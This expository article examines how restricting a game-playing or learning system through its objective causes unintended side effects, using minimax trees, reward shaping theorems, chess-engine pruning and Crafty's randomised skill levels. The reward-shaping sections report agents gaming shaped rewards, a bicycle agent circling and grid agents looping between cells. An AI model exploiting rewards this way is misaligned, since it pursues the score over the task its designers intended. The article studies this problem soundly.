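# Side effects of restricting an AI system by changing its objective

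## What it means to restrict a system through its objective

Designers sometimes want an AI system to do less than it could. A chess program that beats every human is a poor opponent for a beginner, and a fast cleaning robot may need to keep away from the stairs. A restriction is any change a designer makes to weaken a system or keep it from some behaviour. One way to restrict a system is to change its objective, which is whatever its designers built or trained it to maximise, such as a win condition in a game, a reward in a learning system, or a utility function in a planning agent (a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes).

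A system restricted through its objective still plans as well as it did before, but towards a slightly different goal, and the designer rarely works out in advance how this will change its behaviour. A side effect of a restriction is a change in behaviour that the restriction causes and the designer did not intend. The term also covers cases where the restriction fails to restrict the system. How side effects arise is easiest to see in board games, because the objective is exact and a reader can follow every step from score to move by hand.

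### Goals and their stand-ins

The objective in chess gives a win a value of 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that a program able to compute this value for any position would need almost nothing else. It would list the legal moves, compute the value of each resulting position, and play the move with the highest value. Such a function exists for some games, including Nim, where players take matches from piles. A Nim position can be evaluated by writing the pile sizes in binary, one under another. If every column holds an even number of ones, the player to move has a lost position. Otherwise, the player to move has a won position.

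Nobody knows a rule like that for chess, and playing out every line to the end is impractical. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives roughly a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and 10^120 variations over a forty-move game. A machine that checked one variation per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

Chess programs therefore use an evaluation function, a formula or network that scores a position when the program cannot see the final outcome. In a more compact notation than his own, Shannon's illustrative version was

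score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3m + p − 0.5w + 0.1a

Each letter stands for White's count of something minus Black's: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, m for bishops and knights together, p for pawns, w for weak pawns (doubled, backward or isolated) and a for available moves. Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough estimates and added that a serious version would need many more terms. The formula accounts for checkmate indirectly, by giving the king a value of 200, more than all the other terms together. The other terms measure things that tend to go along with winning, and Shannon granted that any such principle probably has counterexamples.

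Samuel's 1959 paper describes a checkers program that improved with practice. He wrote that if the program could look far enough ahead, the programmer would only need to check whether it was still in the game. Since it cannot look that far, the programmer substitutes the ratio of pieces, or some smaller positional advantage when neither side can win a piece within the look-ahead.

Changing the stand-in is different from changing the goal, as Samuel's checkers program shows. A checkers player who cannot move loses, and the program tested for that separately from its scoring formula, which was the stand-in for winning. Samuel noted that reversing the sign of the formula's piece term makes the program play "give-away" checkers, and that learning can then only make it better at giving pieces away. The rule for winning stays the same. If the rule instead made the player who cannot move the winner,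 and the formula stayed the same, the program should still capture pieces for most of the game, because on Samuel's design it maximises the formula until the end of the game comes within its look-ahead. By then it will usually be in a losing position.

Learning systems link the two more closely. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, to collect more total reward over time. This training can also produce the evaluation function. Tesauro (1995) described TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned to evaluate backgammon positions by playing against itself and learning from the outcome. If a designer changes what counts as a good outcome for this type of system and retrains it, the evaluation should change to match, whereas in a hand-written program somebody has to update the evaluation themselves.

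Even so, the designer's change affects particular actions only indirectly, because giving an outcome a bad score doesn't specify which action should change. The textbook section *13.1 Reinforcement Learning Problem* gives the example of a dog whose owner comes home to a mess and says "bad dog". The dog has to work out which of its actions that day caused the reprimand. An action's value also depends on what the learner does afterwards, so an action that looks bad in isolation can turn out to be the best available.

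### A tree with two moves

Search means looking ahead through possible actions and replies before choosing an action. Minimax, the standard form of search for two-player games, assumes that each side picks its best move. It passes scores back from the ends of the lines (the leaves) to the current position, taking the highest score where the program moves and the lowest where the opponent does. Depth is counted in plies, and a ply is one move by one side, so finding a checkmate in five moves takes a depth of 9, according to the documentation of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program.

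Suppose the program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The evaluation function scores the leaves after A at 3 and 5, and the leaves after B at 2 and 9. The opponent picks the lower-scoring leaf each time, so A is worth 3, B is worth 2, and the program plays A. The 9 doesn't affect the choice because a competent opponent will never allow it.

Now suppose the designer wants the program to avoid some feature, such as an isolated pawn, and subtracts 2 from the value of any position that contains one. Of the four leaves, only the one worth 3 has an isolated pawn. Its value drops to 1, so A is worth 1 and the program plays B. There is no isolated pawn on the board at that moment, and there might never be one. Someone watching the game sees only that the program has played a different move.

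Where the subtraction lands, and how large it is, decides whether anything happens:

| Change to the leaves | After A | After B | A is worth | B is worth | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 5 | 2, 9 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 off the 3 | 1, 5 | 2, 9 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 0.5 off the 3 | 2.5, 5 | 2, 9 | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| 2 off the 5 | 3, 3 | 2, 9 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 2 off the 9 | 3, 5 | 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | A |

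The threshold is 1, the gap between the two moves' scores. Taking less than 1 off the 3 doesn't change the move, and taking off 1.1 has the same effect on the move as taking off 100. So a designer who raises the amount gradually should expect no change at first and then a sudden switch. By the original scores, the program then gets a guaranteed 2 instead of a guaranteed 3.

### Where a restriction can sit

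The objective is only one of the places where a designer can intervene. Going roughly from the goal outwards to the finished action, the options are these:

| Place | What the designer changes | Does the objective change? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The win condition, reward or utility function | Yes |
| Evaluation | The formula or network that scores positions | In effect yes, wherever the search stops short of the end |
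| Search effort | Depth, number of positions examined, or time | No, though a shallower search depends more on the evaluation |
| Choice of move | Which of the ranked moves the program plays | No |
| Allowed actions | Which moves the program may consider | No |
| Outside filter | A separate check that can block the chosen action | No, unless the system trains with the filter in place and loses reward when it blocks something |

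Shannon already described two of these. He wrote that a program's strength is easy to adjust by changing the depth of calculation or by adding or omitting terms in the evaluation function. The two methods affect the search tree quite differently, though he listed them side by side as if they were interchangeable. Cutting the depth stops the program from considering later replies, while dropping a term changes the values it assigns to the leaves.

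The standard controls for a game program set search effort and allowed actions separately. Xiangqi Engine's *Interface to Engine*, a set of commands for programs that play Chinese chess, has separate commands to limit the search to a given number of plies, limit it to a given number of nodes (positions examined), and confine it to a list of named moves. A software package for Western chess documented on pkg.go.dev has the same settings and a limit on time per move. None of these settings changes how the program scores a move. If the user leaves A off the list in the small tree, the program plays B and still values it at 2.

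Some programmers prefer to restrict the choice of move. In *Blunder option*, a discussion on a forum for chess programmers, Ferdy advised making the engine as strong as possible and leaving its evaluation and search alone. The engine ranks the available moves by score, and at weaker levels it plays one from lower down the list. Ferdy argued that a strong engine ranks moves reliably, so the programmer knows how bad a "bad" move is. The most extreme version of this approach ignores the ranking and plays any legal move at random. Shannon tried a few games against that strategy, called its play "unbelievably bad", and could generally deliver checkmate in four or five moves.

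An outside filter acts after the choice is made. Samuel's program applied one to its human opponent by checking each move the person entered and rejecting illegal ones. The check did not change what the opponent was trying to achieve or how well they planned.

A designer who wants to rule out a particular behaviour usually has to choose between a penalty and a constraint. A penalty is an amount subtracted from the objective when something disfavoured happens. A constraint is a condition that a plan must meet whatever its score. The 0.5 subtracted in the table is a penalty, and the program plays A despite it. A constraint against any move that lets the opponent create the isolated pawn would exclude A even if its leaves were worth 300 and 500.

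### Four kinds of side effect

Whether a change in behaviour counts as a side effect depends on what the designer wanted. Reversing the sign of the piece term in Samuel's checkers program is a serious failure if the designer wanted a slightly weaker player, but it is the right change if they wanted an opponent for give-away checkers. Once the designer's intention is specified, the unintended results can be divided into four kinds.

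1. The restriction fails to weaken the system. Taking 2 off the 9 in the small tree leaves the program playing A, as before.
2. It weakens the wrong thing. A program set to a beginner's level overlooks a checkmate in one move.
3. It shifts behaviour elsewhere. A program with a heavy penalty on isolated pawns refuses a good exchange several moves before any such pawn could appear.
4. It corrupts an output that people rely on. A program with a distorted evaluation goes on reporting scores, and a student takes them at face value.

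It can be hard to tell when a restriction has failed to weaken a system. A designer who adds random numbers to a chess program's evaluation would usually measure the lost strength in Elo, a rating scale on which a lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 76 per cent. Stockfish's developers warn that Elo differences depend on the time allowed, the starting positions and the pool of opponents, and that ratings from different pools are hard to compare. They also consider it almost impossible to rate their program on the human scale, because a person would first have to win or draw at least a handful of games against it. A restriction could therefore lower a top program's rating by 200 points against other programs while its human opponents still lost every game.

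The overlooked checkmate comes from Blass, a user of Lichess, a free chess site that offers Stockfish at several levels. *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?* describes the second level playing many apparently random moves against a beginner. In one game it missed a mate in one and went on to lose. This is one person's impression of a few games, and a reply in the same discussion attributed the levels to a mixture of limited time, limited depth and an Elo setting, so it is unclear which of these caused the missed mate. The restriction worked in one sense, since the program lost, but it did not provide practice against a plausible beginner.

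Changing an evaluation function shifts a program's behaviour because the same formula scores every position the search reaches. Shannon saw this as a convenience, writing that high values on positional weaknesses produce a positional player, with a different style throughout the game. A designer who raises one of those values to stop a specific habit is making the same kind of change, which can also affect play in other positions.

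Corrupted outputs matter because people use chess programs for analysis as well as for play. Stockfish's developers have rescaled its evaluation so that a score of 1.0 means a 50 per cent chance of winning, calibrated on games against an equally strong opponent. Websites use the program's output to label moves as blunders or brilliancies. If somebody weakens the program by altering its evaluation, 1.0 no longer means a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the error carries over into the labels without any sign that something is wrong. Ferdy's method avoids this problem because the program can play the fifth-best move and still report correctly how much worse it is than the best.

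## How a changed score travels through search to the chosen action

Some changes to a program's scores never change its moves. If a programmer doubles every weight in Shannon's chess formula, every score doubles, but a program that uses plain minimax search still plays the same games. Whether a change affects the moves depends on how the search combines the leaf scores, so a change that has no effect in one program can reverse the choice in another.

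### Rescaling and capping

Minimax only compares scores, so only their order matters. If a designer replaces every leaf score x with f(x), where f is strictly increasing, the higher of any two scores stays higher. The program therefore passes the same leaves up the tree and plays the same move. In the lecture slides *Expecti-Max Search for Stochastic Games*, Weld (2016) calls this property insensitivity to monotonic transformations.

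In the small tree from earlier, move A led to leaves worth 3 and 5, and move B to leaves worth 2 and 9. Squaring the values gives 9 and 25 after A, and 4 and 81 after B. The opponent still picks the lower leaf, so A is now worth 9 and B is worth 4, and the program still plays A. Subtracting 2 from the leaf worth 3 did change the move, because it put that leaf below the one worth 2.

A cap is a borderline case, because it never reverses two scores but can make them equal. With a cap of 4 on the small tree, A is still worth 3 and B is still worth 2. With a cap of 2, all four leaves are worth 2, and the choice depends on something incidental, such as which move the program listed first. Contempt, a chess setting that changes the value of a draw, keeps draws between wins and losses but moves them past some of the evaluation function's intermediate scores, so it can change the move. Random numbers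 added to the leaves, as in the weaker levels of the chess program Crafty, can also change the move where two scores are close. Even an entirely random evaluation has systematic effects after a search. Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, cite experiments by Beal and Smith in which a program with random evaluation played better chess the deeper it searched.

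Minimax suits games where an opponent controls the replies. When chance controls them, as with dice in backgammon, a program usually works with expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The sizes of the scores then matter as well as their order. Weld gives an example with two moves, each leading to two equally likely outcomes. The first move scores 0 or 40, which averages 20, and the second scores 20 or 30, which averages 25, so the program picks the second. Squaring the scores changes the averages to 800 and 650, and the program switches to the first. A minimax program would pick the second move both times because its worst score is higher, 20 against 0 before squaring and 400 against 0 after.

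Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every score, never changes the order of the expected values. If each score x becomes ax + b, where a is positive, each average m becomes am + b.

The only change to the scores that preserves every choice between gambles is to multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each. Any outcome between the worst and the best has the same expected score as a gamble that gives the best outcome with some probability p and the worst otherwise. Its score therefore lies a fraction p of the way from the worst score to the best. New scores that preserve every choice must keep each outcome at the same fraction, and only this kind of change does that.

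A cap breaks this rule. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain score of 4 and an even chance of 10 or 0, and the designer caps all scores to discourage the agent from chasing large gains.

| Cap | Average of the gamble | Sure option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | Gamble |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4 | Gamble |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4 | Sure option |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | Sure option |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Sure option |

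The choice reverses once the cap falls below 8, although a cap of 7 does not change the sure option's score. With the cap at 4, the agent also prefers a sure 4 to a 99 per cent chance of 1,000, because the capped gamble averages 3.96. The designer may have wanted a less ambitious agent, but the cap also makes it extremely cautious.

Most strong Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the results of many sampled lines of play. Rescaling the scores can therefore change a Go program's move even when the same rescaling wouldn't affect a minimax chess program.

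### Bonuses that cancel and bonuses that loop

Reinforcement learning allows one more harmless change, to the rewards given along the way. A learner that is rewarded only at the goal may take very long to reach it even once, so designers often add rewards during training, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried it on an agent that had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal.

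*Policy invariance under reward transformations* reduces the problem to a track with four positions in a row and the goal after the last one. Each move between positions, in either direction, subtracts 1 point, and the step into the goal adds 100. Going straight to the goal scores −3 + 100 = 97. With a bonus of 3 for every forward move between positions, the same route scores 106. But moving one position forward and back now adds 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent can always increase its total by repeating this detour before it reaches the goal.

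Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of extra reward that avoids this. Let Φ, the potential, be a function that gives every state a number. Let γ, the discount factor, be the number by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s' is

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The theorem states that with this extra reward, the best policies are exactly the same as without it. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a path of three steps, discounting each later step once more:

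- Step 1 adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- Step 2 adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- Step 3 adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

The terms γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over T steps the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever route the agent took in between. If the path ends in a state with zero potential, or goes on so long that γᵀ is practically zero, only −Φ(s₀) is left. That term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

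Klassen's slides apply this to the track, without discounting, by giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. Moving forward still earns a bonus of 3, but moving back now carries an extra penalty of 3. The straight ride earns 106 and a ride with one detour earns 104. Without the potentials, the totals are 97 and 95, so a detour lowers the total by 2 either way.

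According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the guarantee originally covered only tasks that run forever or end in an absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the potential must be zero in all terminal states. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) could give more reward for one ending than for another. (Klassen's track can have a potential of 9 at the goal because it has only one ending and no discounting.) The classical result also assumes a potential that stays fixed over time, while many current methods revise the extra reward during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. For tasks with several players, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic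 Games* (2014) proves that shaping of this form leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, meaning the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

The theorem implies that some penalties will not restrict a system once it is fully trained. If a robot loses 5 points when it enters the kitchen and gets them back when it leaves, the change is a potential-based reward, apart from discounting, and the fully trained robot will use the kitchen as much as before. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with such rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with different value estimates, so the penalty acts like an initial bias that training can correct. A penalty that keeps the robot out permanently has to take some other form, and Ng and colleagues showed that any other form may produce suboptimal policies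 unless the designer knows more about the task.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared agents trained with and without the cancelling. The agents crossed small grids with a wall or a line of lava in the way. One bonus rewarded every step that reduced the agent's straight-line distance to the goal and did not penalise steps away. Around any closed loop, this bonus adds up to half the combined rises and falls in potential, so it is positive whenever the potential changes. Stepping back and forth for ever between two neighbouring cells gave a total reward of about 2.0 after discounting, while reaching the goal gave at most 1, plus any bonuses collected on the way. Agents trained with this bonus failed to learn the task in all 20 runs and looped in nearly every episode. Agents given the same distance information in the cancelling form reached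 the goal in 97 per cent of final tests with walls and 61 per cent with lava.

The cancelling form also had side effects during training. The potential rose from −1 at the start towards 0 near the goal, but the theorem also required it to be 0 at lava, since lava ends the episode. Halfway along the route, stepping into lava therefore gave an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the extra rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet. In the first 500,000 steps, 53 per cent of episodes with the straight-line potential ended in lava, compared with 23 per cent without shaping. This was an exploratory result from one small task and one learning algorithm, but the increase matched the prediction that Khabibullaev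 and Dandekar derived from the formula.

Many rewards in current use have no such guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that rewards written by language models do not follow the potential-based form. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which route is best. A bonus on every step can favour longer episodes, as in the bicycle problem.

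### Why behaviour jumps

A whole plan can change suddenly, just as the choice switched from A to B in the small tree. Suppose a cleaning robot has two plans. Plan X cleans the rooms and the landing and has a value of 10, but it passes the top of the stairs, which carries a penalty of 1. Plan Y cleans only the rooms and has a value of 7 and no penalty. The designer multiplies the penalty by a weight w, so X scores 10 − w and Y scores 7.

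For any stair weight below 3, the robot follows plan X and passes just as close to the stairs at 2.9 as at zero. If the designer raises that one number above 3, the search replaces the whole plan with plan Y. The robot then cleans none of the landing, not even the parts far from the stairs, and from the first minute it may visit the rooms in a different order.

For any two plans, the threshold is the difference in value divided by the difference in penalty, here (10 − 7) / (1 − 0) = 3. The threshold therefore changes when the available plans change. In a house where the rooms are already fairly clean, plan Y might be worth only 4, and the threshold would be 6. A weight of 4 would keep the robot away from the stairs in the first house but have no effect in the second. A designer who tests each weight in many houses and plots the average number of visits to the stairs against the weight may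 see a smooth decline, even though the robot switches abruptly in each house.

A moderate weight may not produce a moderate plan. Suppose plan Z cleans half the landing and has a penalty of 0.5. If Z has a value of 8.8, the robot chooses it for weights between 2.4 and 3.6. If Z has a value of 8, the robot never chooses it. At a weight of 3, for example, X and Y both score 7 and Z scores 6.5. The robot prefers Z at some weight only if Z's value is above 8.5, halfway between the values of X and Y. Below that, no weight on this penalty will select Z, even if it is the compromise the designer wanted. A constraint could select it, because if the designer forbids any plan with a penalty above 0.5, the robot compares only Y and Z, and Z's value of 8 is higher than Y's 7.

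### Couplings inside a real engine

Rescaling the scores is guaranteed to leave minimax's choice unchanged only if the search just compares scores with one another. Real chess engines also use scores to decide which lines to examine. They prune, or skip, lines that seem too poor or too good to affect the choice, and several of their pruning tests compare a score with a fixed margin.

In a simplified version of futility pruning, the engine skips a quiet move if its evaluation of the current position plus a margin is less than the score of a move it has already found. With an evaluation of 150 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), a margin of 200 and a known move worth 300, the sum is 350, so the engine examines the quiet move. If the programmer doubles every score but forgets to double the margin, the known move is worth 600 and the sum is 300 + 200 = 500. The engine then skips the quiet move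 and misses any winning combination that starts with it. It plays worse even though all the scores are still in the same order.

Stockfish's programmers ran into this kind of dependence when they adopted a neural network for evaluation in August 2020. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200808-0635* (2020), a test page for one version of the engine, records a change made two days later that let futility pruning apply more often. The programmer who made it wrote that after the "radical change to evaluation approach" the search seemed far from optimal, especially the parts that use a position's evaluation directly. The engine also multiplied the network's output by 1.25 for compatibility with the search and the older evaluation, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200927-0624* (2020). In plain minimax, that multiplier would not change which move is chosen.

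Some rules link the evaluation to the depth of the search. In null-move pruning, the engine tries passing its turn and skips the line if a shallower search still finds its position good enough. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1819* (2026) describes a version in which that search becomes shallower the further the evaluation exceeds the required bound. Under that rule, a programmer who inflates the scores also cuts the depth in some lines. A restriction placed on the evaluation can therefore also change the search effort in this engine, although the two are separate in principle.

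The programmers can safely rescale the score when they output it. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), they made a displayed score of 1.0 correspond to a 50 per cent chance of winning by converting the internal value for output. The pruning rules could go on using the old units.

A penalty on one feature can trigger the same rules. If a designer subtracts 200 centipawns for an isolated pawn, some positions with isolated pawns will fall below a pruning threshold, and the engine will stop examining the moves that follow. It can then miss a forced checkmate that begins by accepting an isolated pawn. The penalty is still smaller than the value of a checkmate, as the designer intended, but the search stops before it reaches the checkmate and can compare the two.

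Stored scores can also make an engine apply a penalty incorrectly. The same position can arise through different orders of moves, so engines keep a table of scores to avoid searching it twice. Each score depends on the evaluation function in use when the engine stored it. If a user switches on a penalty in the middle of a game and the engine keeps its table, the engine in the small tree may reuse the old score of 3 for A and play it, although a fresh search would give A a score of 1. Emptying the table fixes this, but it doesn't help with a penalty that depends on how the engine reached a position, such as a penalty for moving the queen twice. Two routes to the same position share one entry, even when only one of them should carry the penalty.

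Pruning rules also interact with one another. While simplifying Stockfish in 2013, the programmer Lucas Braesch found that a formula could produce negative futility margins and that there was a "hidden interaction" with a separate rule based on the number of moves already searched (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20131107-1846*, 2013). Because so many parts of an engine interact, a programmer usually has to play test games to find out whether a change in evaluation makes the engine stronger or weaker.

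### Measuring a changed evaluation

Results from test games can be misleading. In 2020, AI Factory, a company that makes game apps, described an example from its work on the card game Spades. Its testing system plays many versions of a program against one another with different parameters switched on, so that programmers can see how each parameter performs in different combinations. One parameter, W2, made the program weaker in three tests but stronger in a fourth, by enough to cancel out the other three results.

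According to AI Factory, a version can reach the top partly by luck, because its style of play happens to steer games towards a rare weakness in its opponents. In the company's hypothetical chess example, every version under test defends its king badly after castling, so a version that avoids castling wins more games, even though avoiding castling is bad chess. If a programmer then improves the leading version in some other way, the change may stop it from exploiting this weakness, and the improvement will look like a mistake. The article also mentions a program that, after a series of apparent improvements, lost to its own version from a year earlier.

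This implies that a restrictive setting doesn't weaken a program by a fixed amount. A parameter that weakens it against one set of opponents may strengthen it against another, or in combination with other parameters. AI Factory lists four remedies and isn't satisfied with any of them. Programmers can discard the results that go against the trend, which comes close to cherry-picking. They can wait for one improvement large enough to outweigh the lucky advantage, or combine several small ones. They can also try to find and repair the weakness, but it may show up only as a slight skew over thousands of games.

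The W2 result may be partly due to chance, as the company's later work suggests. In *Something will get that best score*, Rollason simulated the testing process with random numbers instead of a real game. He gave 32 imaginary versions slightly different true strengths and let each play 200 games. In the run he shows, the winner scored 122 to 78. A standard statistical test for a single match would give a 99.9 per cent chance that this version was stronger than its opposition. But its true expected score was 49.7 per cent, slightly below average, which ranked it 21st of the 32.

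The test fails because it assumes that the programmer chose the version before seeing the results. If 32 equally strong versions each play 200 games, the luckiest will typically score about 57 per cent, which looks like a lead of roughly 50 Elo, and the unluckiest about 43 per cent. So a designer who tries 32 ways of weakening a program and keeps the one with the worst results is likely to overestimate its effect.

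Rollason also simulated a programmer who repeats this ten times, each time building on the apparent winner. With 50 games per version, about 21 per cent of the projects ended with a weaker program than they started with. With 400 games, that figure fell to 0.07 per cent, but the average project still achieved less than half of the possible improvement. Matching the versions against opponents closer to their own strength raised the 400-game average to about 79 per cent of the possible improvement.

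Detecting small effects takes far more games than that. The 2026 change to Stockfish's null-move pruning passed a test of 85,504 games, in which the new version won 22,383 and lost 22,000. More games will not reveal a fault that every version in the test shares. Rollason warns that a bad edit to a program that all versions share can weaken them equally, and the results between them will look normal.

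## Weakening a chess program by randomising its evaluation

Robert Hyatt's chess program Crafty had a "skill" setting that ran from 100, its normal strength, down to 1. Below 100, Crafty mixed random numbers into its evaluation. Hyatt gave the formula for the lowest level in a 2010 forum discussion, posting as bob, in *Questions for the Stockfish team*:

score = 0.01 × evaluation + 0.99 × random number

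The random number was between 0 and 100 centipawns, so it was never worth more than a pawn. Higher levels gave more weight to the real evaluation.

Minimax only compares scores, so even noise of less than a pawn can matter if it is large relative to the real evaluation. Dividing the level 1 formula by 0.01 gives the full evaluation plus a random number of up to 99 pawns. The equivalent noise is up to 1 pawn at level 50 and up to 9 pawns, about a queen, at level 10. Noise large enough to hide a queen's advantage ought to make a program play terribly, and Hyatt wanted level 1 to play at 800 Elo or less.

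Crafty at level 1 turned out to be much stronger than expected. Somebody had included it in a large rating list, where its rating slowly climbed above 1750. Hyatt looked into the complaint and agreed that the level was far too strong. He had tested the setting only down to level 50, because Crafty was already 400 points below his weakest opponent there. He had expected its strength to collapse below that level, but it levelled off.

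Hyatt then wrote that Crafty played well above 2000 Elo with a purely random evaluation and its normal search. When he also disabled search extensions, reductions and null-move pruning, it still played at about 1800, roughly 1,000 points below full strength. A person rated 1800 would be a good club player, though ratings of programs and people are hard to compare.

### The best of many random scores

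Hyatt called the cause the Beal effect, after Don Beal, who had reported it in the 1990s. Suppose every leaf of the search tree gets a random score between 0 and 1. Where the program has n moves, each leading to a leaf, it takes the highest of n random scores. All n scores fall below x with probability xⁿ, so the average of the highest is

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

When scores are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the highest of the program's n moves averages n/(n + 1), which is 0.80 with 4 moves and about 0.976 with 40. The opponent takes the lowest score, which averages 1/(n + 1), or 0.20 with 4 replies and about 0.024 with 40. The search therefore gives higher values to lines that leave the program with many moves and the opponent with few, even though the individual scores contain no information about the position.

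A player with more pieces usually has more moves available (greater mobility). A program that loses its queen loses all the queen's moves, and one that captures a rook takes away the rook's moves from its opponent. A search that favours mobility therefore tends to choose moves that win pieces and avoid losing them. This effect is absent at a depth of one ply, because each move gets a single random score and is equally likely to score highest.

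Depth also changes the kind of mobility the search finds. QED, another user in the discussion, described a program that could either recapture a knight or move its queen to the centre. With a 3-ply search, it moves the queen because the queen has more moves from there. With a 7-ply search, it finds that the opponent can drive the queen away, and that being a knight down then leaves it with fewer moves. The example was an illustration, not a measured result, but it shows why deeper search might favour lasting advantages over temporary ones.

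Hyatt's own arithmetic was rougher. Using scores from 0 to 99, he put the chance of getting a 99 at 4 in 100 with 4 legal moves and 50 in 100 with 50. The first figure is nearly right, but the second is too high because more than one move can score 99. The chance that none of 50 moves scores 99 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is about 39 per cent.

| Moves | Average best score, from 0 to 1 | Chance of a top score, 100 possible values | Chance of a top score, 10 possible values |
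|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 4% | 34% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 10% | 65% |
| 40 | 0.976 | 33% | 99% |
| 50 | 0.980 | 39% | 99% |

The correction doesn't affect Hyatt's explanation, since 39 per cent is still far more than 4. It matters more for a remedy he was trying, using only 10 possible values. He thought that 10 moves would then almost guarantee a top score, so the search could hardly distinguish 10 moves from 40. The actual chances are still clearly different, at 65 per cent for 10 moves and 99 per cent for 40. He did find that the smaller range weakened the program, but the arithmetic gives less reason than he thought to expect a large effect.

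### A dispute over the last one per cent

Some programmers in the discussion didn't believe that random scores could produce this strength. Daniel Shawul tried a random evaluation in his own engine and reported that it played terribly, "not even close to 1000 elo". Tord Romstad had tried the same thing with Stockfish. Another participant, lkaufman, described the gap between the two programs as the difference between 800 and 1800, and suspected that the 1 per cent of real evaluation left in Crafty's formula was the cause.

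Hyatt replied that this part was irrelevant. A lost pawn changes the score by 1 point, while the random part contributes up to 99. He also said he had tested purely random scores and found no difference, but he gave no separate results for that test.

His comparison understates the influence of the real evaluation, because the scores that reach the top of the tree vary less than single random numbers. The best of 40 random scores between 0 and 99 has a standard deviation of only about 2.4 points. Losing a queen lowers every later score by about 9 points, much more than that variation. A search could therefore get some information about material from the remaining 1 per cent, at least when big pieces are involved. With only 10 possible random values, a queen would be worth almost the whole range.

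Other differences between the engines could have mattered. Crafty still recognised checkmates and draws by repetition at level 1. Hyatt suggested that a very fast game might not give the search enough depth, but lkaufman pointed out that Romstad's game had used one of the slower time limits that Hyatt recommended. The sign of the random numbers may have mattered too. Programs usually score a leaf from the point of view of the side to move, so a score that is always positive favours that side. This makes no difference if every line has the same length, but real searches extend some lines and shorten others, so Gerd Isenberg suggested random numbers centred on zero.

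Nobody in the discussion resolved the disagreement, so the figure of 1800 should not be taken as a general result for random evaluation. The direction of the effect is better supported because Beal and Smith had tested it under more controlled conditions.

### Beal and Smith's experiments

Beal and Smith reported in *Random Evaluations in Chess* (1994) that a program with random scores plays at random when it searches one ply, but gets stronger rapidly as it searches deeper.

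A match between this program and a random mover would be unfair, because any program that looks ahead will find some checkmates, however it scores other positions. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Search with Random Leaf Values*, Beal and Smith therefore gave the opponent a search of the same depth. The opponent recognised finished games but scored every other leaf as zero, and it chose at random between moves with equal values. Both programs could find the same checkmates, so any difference in their results had to come from the random scores.

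The programs recognised stalemate and four cases in which neither side has enough pieces to give checkmate, but ignored the rules on threefold repetition and fifty moves without progress. To stop games going on for ever, Beal and Smith ended them after 200 moves and awarded the win to the side with more material. According to the wiki, this happened rarely.

The Chessprogramming wiki reports that a five-ply search was enough to win all 100 games against a random player, but its wording doesn't make clear which of the two searching programs played them. In another forum discussion, *random evaluation perturbation factor*, Isenberg recalled from memory that the program with random leaf scores beat the one that chose at random between its moves, and that the margin grew with search depth. He gave no scores.

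In a second experiment, closer to what a designer would do with a real engine, Beal and Smith evaluated positions mainly by material and added a random number worth less than a pawn. At five plies, the randomised version scored 63 per cent against a version without the random number, a lead of about 90 Elo. They then improved the material count by following captures to their end first. With that change, the randomised version scored 97 per cent, a lead of about 600 Elo.

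So random noise can make a program much stronger or make it weaker, depending on what its evaluation already contains. A program that only counts material has no way to choose between moves that keep material level, and the noise gives it a rough preference for mobility. The more reliable count probably helped because noise can't do much for a program that misjudges half-finished exchanges. Crafty already had a detailed evaluation, so the noise obscured better information and made the program weaker.

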